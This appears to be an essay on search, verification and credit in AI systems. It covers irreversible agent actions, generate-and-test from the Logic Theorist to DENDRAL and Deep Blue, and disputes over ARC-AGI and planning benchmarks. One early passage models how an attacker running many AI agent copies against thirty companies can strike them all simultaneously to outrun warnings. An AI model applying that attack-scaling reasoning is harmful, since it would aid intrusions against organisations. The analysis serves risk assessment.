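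Backups work on the real system but restore only what they contain. If a shop copies its database every hour, restoring the latest copy can erase up to an hour of genuine orders, and no backup can recall a sent email. Backups are also reliable only if the agent lacks permission to delete them.

A dry run predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. Simple checks can take little computation. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a program that examines shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 commands are invalid, it stops about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones. It also can't detect when a valid command is unwise, such as one that deletes the wrong folder.

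Some mistakes produce no error message. Althoubi also tested edits that identify a place in a file by its line number. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits corrupted it without warning. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed visibly instead, so the agent could try again. Changing the format of an edit can therefore make a silent failure recoverable with almost no extra work.

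Simulation lets an agent make its mistakes in practice, before the real task. A pilot can crash a simulator hundreds of times and still land a real aircraft on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning can train an agent in the same way. If the simulation is realistic enough, the real task needs no reset. An aircraft is easier to simulate realistically than a rival government because engineers understand the physics of flight.

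The last option is to ask a person, which takes their time and attention. In the example of twenty steps with a fifth of the failures permanent, a reviewer who stops 80% of the permanent mistakes before they happen would raise the agent's completion rate from 81% to about 96%. But if she has to approve every step, much of the benefit of automation disappears, and she may start approving without reading. Asking her only about actions that can't be exactly undone takes less of her time, provided the system can recognize them.

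### Many targets instead of many tries

These limits apply to a single target, but an attacker with a list of companies can try each one. With p at 5% and d at 50%, as before, she has about a 10% chance against each company. If the attempts are independent, thirty companies give her about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Software makes this easier because an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened test network cost $168, so thirty would cost about $5,000. A human team would have to attack the companies one after another or hire more experts.

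But a failed attack can warn the other companies. Suppose that each company that repels the attack has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that protects all the rest. The detection formula applies again, with each company counting as one try, and the attacker's chance of at least one success is then only about 34%, however many companies she targets. She can avoid this limit by attacking all thirty companies in the same hour, before a warning from one can help another.

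Shared defenses also weaken the reply. If there is a 50% chance that all the companies have installed a repair that blocks her method, her chance of succeeding at least once can't exceed 50%, no matter how many she attacks. If the repair is missing, the method may work against a large share of them, so shared defenses also make the worst case worse.

Some aims require a specific target. Someone who wants a particular company's files gains nothing by breaking into another company, and the leaders of a failed coup are unlikely to get a second chance. Parts of the plan may still be repeatable. An intruder can practice on a copy of the company's software, and the company may have hundreds of employees to deceive. But those employees can warn each other, so one failed attempt to deceive them can make the others more likely to be detected.

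The lack of a reset also matters less as single attempts become more reliable, as they did on AISI's hardened network, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Those runs give a good estimate of p for that network but almost no information about d, because nobody was responding to alerts.

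## Generate-and-test in early AI and the charge of brute force

Even an attacker with unlimited retries has to choose what to try, because the possibilities usually multiply much faster than any computer can test them. The first AI researchers faced this problem in the 1950s, and critics have accused AI programs of "brute force" ever since.

### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum

In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. Their paper *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) compared it with a method they called the British Museum algorithm. This method starts from the axioms, applies every permitted rule in every possible way, and checks whether each result is the theorem to be proved. The name refers to the typing monkeys mentioned earlier, who would eventually reproduce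 every book in the museum. The algorithm would take far too long to reach most interesting theorems.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem. To prove a statement C, it might look for a known theorem of the form "A implies C" and then try to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Its shortcuts could make it miss a proof that blind enumeration would eventually have found. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented this kind of selective search as an account of how people think.

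### A weak method

Newell later classed generate-and-test as a "weak method", a method that needs little knowledge of the task. Such methods apply to many tasks but solve few of them efficiently. In 1969 he explained that each extra condition in the statement of a problem gives a method more to exploit, so specialized methods tend to be more powerful. Laird and Newell nevertheless suggested in *A Universal Weak Method* that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

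To solve 5x + 2 = 3x + 10, a simple generator produces 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a test substitutes each number into the equation until 4 works. The same generator can solve a different equation if someone changes the test. A better generator subtracts 3x and 2 from both sides and divides by 2. It produces only the right answer, so it needs no test, but it works only on equations of this form.

Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, use the term "test incorporation" for moving knowledge from the test into the generator. They tried to derive the other weak methods from plain generate-and-test by doing this. Test incorporation accounted for most of the derivation, but some methods also required reformulating the problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar effect, since the trained model produces fewer candidates that its verifier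 would reject.

### How DENDRAL cut down its candidates

DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965, aimed to work out how the atoms in a molecule are connected. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses.

The generator listed every possible arrangement of the atoms exactly once. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum compare it to a program that lists the legal moves in chess, because the only chemistry built into it was the number of bonds each atom can form. A second program predicted the fragments each arrangement would produce and compared them with the measured ones.

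Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, report that this arrangement broke down because "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive". They therefore made the generator reject candidates before it had finished building them. Some rules excluded unstable molecules, and others excluded molecules that didn't fit the measurements. For example, a certain group of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms has a mass of 59, so if the instrument had recorded no fragment of that mass, the generator built no molecules containing that group.

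| Amino acid | Possible structures | Chemically plausible | Actually generated | Rank of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

The rule that used the measurements relied on a very simple theory, which worked for amino acids but failed on more complex molecules. The researchers then had the full prediction program check partial structures. This also failed, because the program was slow and was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outward from the center.

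Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that rules written for one family of molecules made the DENDRAL program up to 30,000 times faster than it was with its most general methods. But in most of chemistry, where it had no such rules, it performed like a novice or worse. In *DENDRAL* (1993), Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues credit the program's success to specific knowledge, which they consider more important than the method of reasoning.

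### Intelligence as the avoidance of search

Newell and Simon gave the general argument in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. In their account, a system is intelligent to the extent that its generator produces real solutions early. If solutions were scattered completely at random, one system could find them sooner than another only by luck.

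A large search is not a sign of intelligence. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. If each step offers B choices and a solution takes D steps, there are B^D paths to consider. With six steps, ten choices at each step give a million paths, but three give only 729. A selective generator reduces B, but this usually only postpones the exponential growth in the number of paths.

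They warned against relying on fast computers to make up for a generator that lacks knowledge of the problem. They knew of no theoretical reason why brute-force search couldn't produce good chess, but they thought experience had made this approach look much less promising.

### Lighthill and the chess machines

The applied mathematician James Lighthill had already made the growth of search central to a case against AI. In a report for Britain's Science Research Council, Lighthill (1973) blamed much of the field's disappointing record on a failure to recognize the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge. He wrote that in theorem proving this growth had quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

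Lighthill praised DENDRAL for the detailed chemistry built into it. But he also thought that its need for this knowledge counted against the more ambitious claims for AI, because the program depended on what people had already learned from solving similar problems. He and the researchers he criticized therefore agreed that search needs knowledge, but disagreed about who deserves the credit when it succeeds.

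McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The British Museum comparison of 1957 supports this claim. But recognizing the problem did not mean they had solved it, so Lighthill may have been partly right about why progress had been slow.

McCarthy's own complaint about brute force, in his 1997 *Science* article "AI as Sport", was that computer chess researchers had pursued tournament victories at the expense of science. He wrote that genetics would have developed the same way if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

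In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining more than 100 million positions a second. Kasparov later compared its intelligence to that of an alarm clock, but during the match some of its play had seemed so human to him that he suspected a grandmaster was helping it. Deep Blue also used a great deal of chess knowledge. Its designers gave it about 8,000 features for judging positions and an opening library prepared with grandmasters, and it searched further along the most forcing lines of play.

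### Three different accusations

"Brute force" can mean that a system tries possibilities without guidance, that it needs a great deal of computation to succeed, or that it works differently from human thought. Any one of these can be true of a system without the others.

| | No guidance | Much computing | Unlike human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person trying all 1,000 codes on a bicycle lock | Yes | No | No |
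| British Museum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DENDRAL | No | No | Partly |
| Deep Blue | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaCode | No | Yes | Mostly |

The charge of brute force implies a poor generator only when it means that the search lacks guidance. When it means heavy computing, the result is expensive, which limits who can repeat it until prices fall. When it means that the method is unlike human thought, the charge matters to a psychologist, but it doesn't change the fact that Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue.

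### How many bits selection can supply

The guidance a generator provides can be measured. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of N samples supplies at most log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for AlphaCode's million samples. This limit covers every step after sampling, including the example tests, the grouping of programs and the official verdict.

Now suppose that the correct program is 200 tokens long. AlphaCode's vocabulary had 8,000 tokens, so specifying one such program from scratch takes

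200 × log₂ 8,000 ≈ 2,600 bits

A generator that picked every token at random would produce the correct program about once in 10^780 samples. This assumes only one program is correct, but programmers can write the same solution in many ways. If 10^100 programs of this length were correct, finding any one of them would still take about 2,260 bits of information.

To have an even chance of including a correct program among a million samples, the generator must produce one about once in 1.4 million tries. Selection then supplies only about 20 bits, so the generator must have supplied more than 2,200 bits, or about 99% of the total.

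The distance d that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n gives a slightly lower limit. Averaged over the outputs it picks, selection can raise the logarithm of an output's probability by at most d², which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. For a million samples, this is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits.

AlphaCode's search was therefore very far from blind, but this doesn't mean that the generator contributed 99% of the problem-solving. Many of its bits went into details that programmers handle almost automatically, such as closing brackets and spelling variable names consistently, and the last 20 bits may have included the idea that solved the problem. The calculation also doesn't show where the generator's knowledge came from. AlphaCode learned mostly from code that people had written, so Lighthill could have repeated his point about human knowledge.

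The division between generator and test can also be much more even. For leucine, DENDRAL's generator reduced about 10,000 structures to 288, a reduction of 5.1 bits. The test then excluded 277 of those, leaving 11, a further reduction of 4.7 bits.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that can solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−l). If a program needs t seconds to produce a solution and have it checked, the search takes about t × 2^l seconds. More generally, finding a solution to which the search assigns probability P takes about t/P seconds.

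Levin proved that no other method is faster than his search by more than a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long and takes one second to run, the search could last about 4 × 10^22 years. A generator that produced that program once in a million tries, at one second per try, would take about twelve days on average to find it.

Repeated sampling follows the same rule, since a solution with probability P takes an average of 1/P samples to find. Levin's search derives P from the program's length alone, whereas a language model's P depends on the problem statement and on what the model learned from earlier solutions.

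### Would a longer program need 10^60 samples?

Ernest Davis called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment, but he also saw in it "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet". In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he reasoned that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. If 20 lines take a million samples, 200 lines, a typical assignment for a second-year student, might take 10^60. He added that nobody could be sure without testing it.

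This estimate amounts to assuming that each line has an independent 50% chance of being correct. Twenty such lines would all be correct about once in a million tries, and 200 about once in 10^60. The result is extremely sensitive to the chance per line.

| Chance that a line is right | Samples for 20 lines | Samples for 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 10^60 |
| 79% | 100 | 10^20 |
| 95% | 3 | about 30,000 |
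| 99% | about 1 | 7 |

Davis's extrapolation holds if the generator doesn't improve, mistakes are about equally likely on every line, and nothing checks the program until it is complete. AlphaCode nearly met these conditions, since it wrote each program in one pass.

Later systems overcame this problem partly by using better generators. AlphaCode 2 matched AlphaCode's result with about 100 samples, which corresponds to the second row of the table. That improvement alone would have left 200-line programs out of reach. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length in every row, but at 99% accuracy per line the growth hardly matters for a program of this length.

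Checking the work in stages reduces the number of tries even further. Bennett and Dietterich give opening a combination safe as the standard example of generate-and-test. A safe with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations. If it is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries. At AlphaCode's rate of a million samples per 20 lines, a 200-line program would take 10^60 samples if it could only be tested whole, but ten million if a programmer could divide it into ten parts and test each separately.

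For this to work, the parts must be testable on their own, and the plan that joins them must be right, because otherwise the program may fail even if every part passes its tests. Models that run their code and read the error messages get some of the same benefit, as do systems that divide a Lean proof into lemmas.

Davis also objected that AlphaCode depended completely on the example tests in each problem statement. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them, while human contestants could usually manage. The criticism was fair, because the example tests removed about 99% of AlphaCode's samples. It applies less to models that write their own tests, but contest problems still come with examples, so recent contest results don't show how much worse those models would do without them.

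### Sutton's defense of search

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In his view, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess were poor losers after Deep Blue's victory, when they dismissed its search as brute force and said that people don't play that way.

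The early programs only partly fit Sutton's account. DENDRAL succeeded because chemists supplied specialized rules, and Deep Blue combined its search with thousands of features chosen by people. Sutton argues that building in such knowledge helps in the short run but eventually holds back progress. AlphaCode fits his account better because its generator learned to write programs from examples. But his examples include chess and Go, in which the rules determine the winner and a computer can play millions of practice games. Those games are weaker evidence about tasks in which a system can't easily find out whether it has succeeded.

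## How skeptics have credited systems that include a verifier

When a model and a verifier succeed together, people disagree about which deserves the credit. Enthusiasts accuse skeptics of raising the standard each time a system meets it, while skeptics object that the model is being credited with work its verifier did. Several skeptics published their standards before the results came in, so readers can compare those standards with what the skeptics said afterwards.

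### Kambhampati: proposals from the model, guarantees from the checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies automated planning, in which a program finds a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but are good at proposing plans for something else to check. In their LLM-Modulo design, outside programs called critics test each plan the model proposes. If a plan fails, the critics report the failure, sometimes listing what went wrong, and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only after every critic that tests correctness has accepted it.

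One test case is Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 34% of the problems. Adding VAL, a program that checks whether each move is legal and the plan reaches its goal, raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds of feedback. If each of 15 tries had an independent 34% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time, so GPT-4 probably kept failing on the same hard problems despite the feedback.

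Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and objects, which make no difference to an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved about 4% of these problems at best on its own and about 10% with VAL. Kambhampati and colleagues see this as a sign that the model recalls plans instead of working them out. VAL did the same job in both versions, so the drop from 82% on ordinary Blocksworld to 10% came from the model, which proposed too few plausible plans for even a perfect checker to help much.

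GPT-4 was also poor at checking answers. On a task that required coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color, it was no better at judging colorings than at producing them. Having it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring.

Kambhampati and colleagues credit the model as well as the verifier. In their design, the model generates plans, converts them into the format each critic needs, and helps experts describe the rules that the critics enforce. For travel planning, it suggested which critics were necessary and wrote working code for some of them, so part of the credit for the verifier also belongs to the model.

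The travel results also show that a system with a checker can still fail on most requests. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) used 180 travel requests. Asking the model to reason step by step produced an acceptable itinerary for 2.2% of them, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, produced none. Adding critics raised the figure to 15%. According to *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), an earlier study of the same benchmark, the critics came from the benchmark's own scoring rules. Using those rules is fair for checking a budget that the traveler has stated, but a real traveler may not have written down every rule that the benchmark enforces.

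In October 2024, Kambhampati's group applied the same standard to OpenAI's o1. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* calls o1 a step towards general planning systems, but reports that it failed on harder problems and gave incoherent plans for most of the impossible ones. Adding a verifier raised its score on hard graph coloring to as much as 94%. In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model with a verifier did as well or better.

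The group concluded that o1 remained "fallible and without guarantees". That is also true of every human planner, and it would be true of a model that planned correctly 99.9% of the time. A standard of guaranteed correctness will always favor the checker, however good the model becomes. By contrast, the claim that models plan badly can be tested on each new model, and these results cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

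### Chollet and Greenblatt's 2,048 programs

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can handle tasks unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

Chollet explained his standard in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He doubted that a language model would score 80% within a year. If one did, he would ask how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still amount to memorization. He said he would change his mind if models repeatedly adapted on the spot to tasks new to them. He expected the eventual solution to be a search through possible programs,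 guided by a neural network.

Soon afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about two thousand Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model repair the most promising failures. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists his entry at 43% on 100 puzzles that the organizers had not published. GPT-4o scored 5% on the same puzzles when it answered directly. The extra 38 points came from the repeated sampling, the check against the example pairs, the repairs and Greenblatt's carefully written prompts.

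In September 2024, Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, said in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* that this entry's accuracy rose with the number of programs in a way that resembled brute-force search. It added that a system might appear intelligent if it eventually finds the right answer, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". But in December, Chollet and colleagues called the entry the first exciting accomplishment of the year and classed it with methods that go beyond blind search.

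Both descriptions can be true. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of programs, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that reaching 85% this way would take about 100 million programs per puzzle. That is between 15 and 16 doublings from 2,048, for a gain of less than three percentage points per doubling. But choosing one of 2,048 programs supplies at most 11 bits of information, and the rest of each working program had to come from GPT-4o.

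ARC Prize also wrote that brute force "and zero AI" could solve at least half of the puzzles. It cited the 2020 competition, in which 49% of a different set of 100 puzzles were each solved by at least one team. That figure is coverage across all the entries, and the best single entry scored about 20%. Greenblatt's 43%, by contrast, came from a system that had to choose its own answers.

By 2024 a single brute-force entry had scored 40%, about the same as Greenblatt's. Such programs search combinations of operations designed for these puzzles, whereas GPT-4o wrote in an ordinary programming language. The brute-force programs therefore owe much of their success to their designers' knowledge, as DENDRAL did.

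### Chollet and o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored above 80%, a level Chollet had doubted a language model would reach within a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on the 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
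| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The extra samples used about 170 times as much compute and added about 12 points. With only six samples, o3 scored far higher than Greenblatt's system had with thousands of programs, so the 100-guesses objection doesn't explain most of its result. But each of o3's samples was about 56,000 tokens long, which is enough to try and reject many ideas before answering.

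The costs are estimates that have changed with OpenAI's prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for a six-sample run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772, although the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize says it currently uses. The token count is therefore a steadier measure of the work than the dollar cost.

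Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough that went beyond brute force, and he accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He described o3 as searching through "programs" written in ordinary language, probably guided by a model that evaluates them. He said this differed in two ways from the search he had been advocating. A computer can't run such programs to see whether they work, so another model has to evaluate them, and the system depended on reasoning examples from people.

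Chollet acknowledged that this description was partly a guess, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. What deserves the credit depends on whether he guessed correctly. If a separate program directed the search, o3 resembled the hybrid that Chollet had predicted, but if the model had learned to search within its own reasoning, his doubts about language models had been proved wrong sooner than he expected. Patel had told him in June that optimists expected reinforcement learning on successful reasoning to supply the missing ability within a couple of years. Chollet had replied that this was an empirical question, though he expected it to be the hard part.

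His caveat about training doesn't make the forecast correct. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the public training puzzles (75% of them), far fewer than millions. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody knew how much it had helped.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%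 on the public games. OpenAI argues that benchmarks should test models with the settings that customers use.

ARC Prize now reports a standard score, which compares companies' models under the same conditions, and an adapter score, which measures how well a model does with the features designed for it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize also tested the model with a harness that let it write and run code, and credited those results to the model and its tools together because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

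TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The title goes too far, though, because the model mattered as well as the adapter's memory. The adapter preserves the model's own earlier work and supplies no answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features. The games were different, but Sol's score with the official harness was lower on the unpublished games (7.8%) than on the public ones, so easier games probably don't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead.

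The games also measure trial and error better than the number of samples does, because ARC Prize counts every move. In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves needed. The result also counts against a broad reading of Kambhampati's claim, because the model had to plan in unfamiliar games without an outside program to check its plans. But it could still see what each move did, and the games are much simpler than most real planning.

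### Marcus and the hybrid systems

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. He calls this neurosymbolic AI. In July 2024, days after Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal result, he called it one of the few AI reports that year to excite him (Marcus, 2024, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*). He counted both DeepMind systems as successes for his approach because each pairs a language model with a symbolic checker. In *AlphaGeometry2*, he attributes the core of the geometry system's reasoning to a kind of symbolic prover that people have built since the late 1950s.

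He was far more critical of plain language models, writing in the July essay that they "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and that developers must therefore either abandon them or make them components of larger systems. His evidence included altered riddles that ChatGPT answered as if they were the familiar versions. He also called it "a kind of cheat" that people had translated the olympiad problems into formal language for the systems he praised.

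Marcus compared a whole hybrid system, including its proof checker and days of computing, with a chatbot that had neither. The hybrid did better, but measuring how much the symbolic part contributed requires testing the same model with and without that part, as Kambhampati's group did with VAL.

The systems that wrote prose proofs for the 2025 olympiad were a harder test of his view. They didn't need anyone to translate the problems, and they worked without Lean, although a checker may have helped in training.

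A defender of Marcus could cite that possibility, or the code that many models now run while they work, and call these systems neurosymbolic too. The term allows this. Scientific American describes its definition as blurry, and Marcus says that it covers "a very large universe". But if a language model that runs a short program counts as a hybrid, nearly every recent success supports him, and the claim that AI needs hybrids predicts very little.

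### Kapoor and Narayanan: retries and cost

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have asked whether AI agents succeed because of their design or because they make repeated attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), they and three colleagues compared elaborate programming agents with simpler methods on HumanEval. One method called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem description. Another also made the output more random with each retry, and a third switched to a more expensive model after a failure. The simple methods were about as accurate as the best agents, and one of the agents cost more than fifty times as much as a simple retry method.

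The comparison suggests that the tests and the extra attempts produced most of the improvement on this benchmark. The developers had credited the agents' sophisticated methods for reflecting on mistakes and searching for alternatives. The comparison doesn't show that elaborate agents are useless on longer tasks, where a model can't just start again.

Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to report cost alongside accuracy and to compare new agents with simple retries. Otherwise a developer can raise a score by making more attempts and present the gain as the result of a better design. ARC Prize reached a similar position. Chollet and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a score should be attributed to an approach together with its computing budget, and after o3 the organization began requiring its results to include efficiency.

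### Three rules of credit

Three rules for assigning credit recur in these disputes. Under the bare-model rule, only one answer from the model, produced without outside help, counts. Under the whole-system rule, everything that contributed to the result counts. Under the rule of use, everything counts except what the eventual user would not have, such as an answer key.

Conclusions about Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance on the 128 math word problems that Brown and colleagues used differ greatly depending on which rule is applied. The table shows the results under each rule for this case and for Greenblatt's entry.

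| Rule | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | GPT-4o, ARC-AGI puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 27% | 5% |
| Whole system | 98.44% | 43% |
| System in use | 41.41% | 43% |

The system that scores 98.44% includes Llama, 10,000 samples per problem and an answer key. Without the key the score falls to 41.41%, so anyone who quotes 98.44% as Llama's ability is giving the model credit for the key.

The whole-system rule and the rule of use agree on Greenblatt's entry, because every ARC puzzle comes with the examples that his system used as tests. Someone who gives GPT-4o a problem without such examples would not have that check, and might get little more than the model produces alone. The answer under the rule of use therefore depends on which use is specified.

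The bare-model rule has become harder to apply now that models do much of their own checking within a single answer. With GPT-6 Astra, people dispute whether a model's memory of its own reasoning is part of the model. The best available practice is to report results under several clearly labeled conditions, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

### Did the skeptics move the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means changing a standard after somebody has met it. Chollet and Marcus both made bad forecasts, which is different. In July 2024, for example, Marcus wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau, and o3's results came out five months later.

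Kambhampati asked for guarantees before o1 appeared, and his group held to that standard afterwards. Its new name for o1, "large reasoning model", protects the title claim that language models can't plan, but the group tested o1 on the same kinds of problem and reported its progress.

Chollet is the clearest case against the charge, because his judgment moved in the models' favor. In June 2024 he said that adaptation to new tasks would change his mind. In September ARC Prize wrote that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data. In December Chollet agreed that o3 had shown such adaptation, and he said that the o series had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they had learned.

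ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark that Chollet then promoted, had been in preparation since 2022. He and his colleagues had announced it in a report that still described the original puzzles as unbeaten, which weakens any objection that he turned to a harder test only after o3's result. In the same report, they attributed slow progress on the puzzles to a lack of progress towards general intelligence, yet Chollet said after o3 that solving them would not prove general intelligence. Both statements can be true if the puzzles are a necessary test of general intelligence but not a sufficient one.

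The charge is stronger against Marcus, though his basic position has been stable. In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many, and in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against the idea that scaling is all AI needs. But the term "neurosymbolic" never had a fixed boundary, so a new success can be classified to suit the argument. Saying in advance which systems count as plain language models would fix this.

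### When enthusiasts credit the model with its verifier's work

The opposite charge is also sometimes justified. Samadi and colleagues said o1-ioi won an olympiad gold medal by filtering its programs, although its filtered entry had missed even bronze. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

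But the model usually contributes something too. In AlphaProof Nexus's basic loop, the smaller models had the same checker as the larger one and solved none of the nine Erdős problems. Similarly, GPT-4 gained little from VAL on Mystery Blocksworld.
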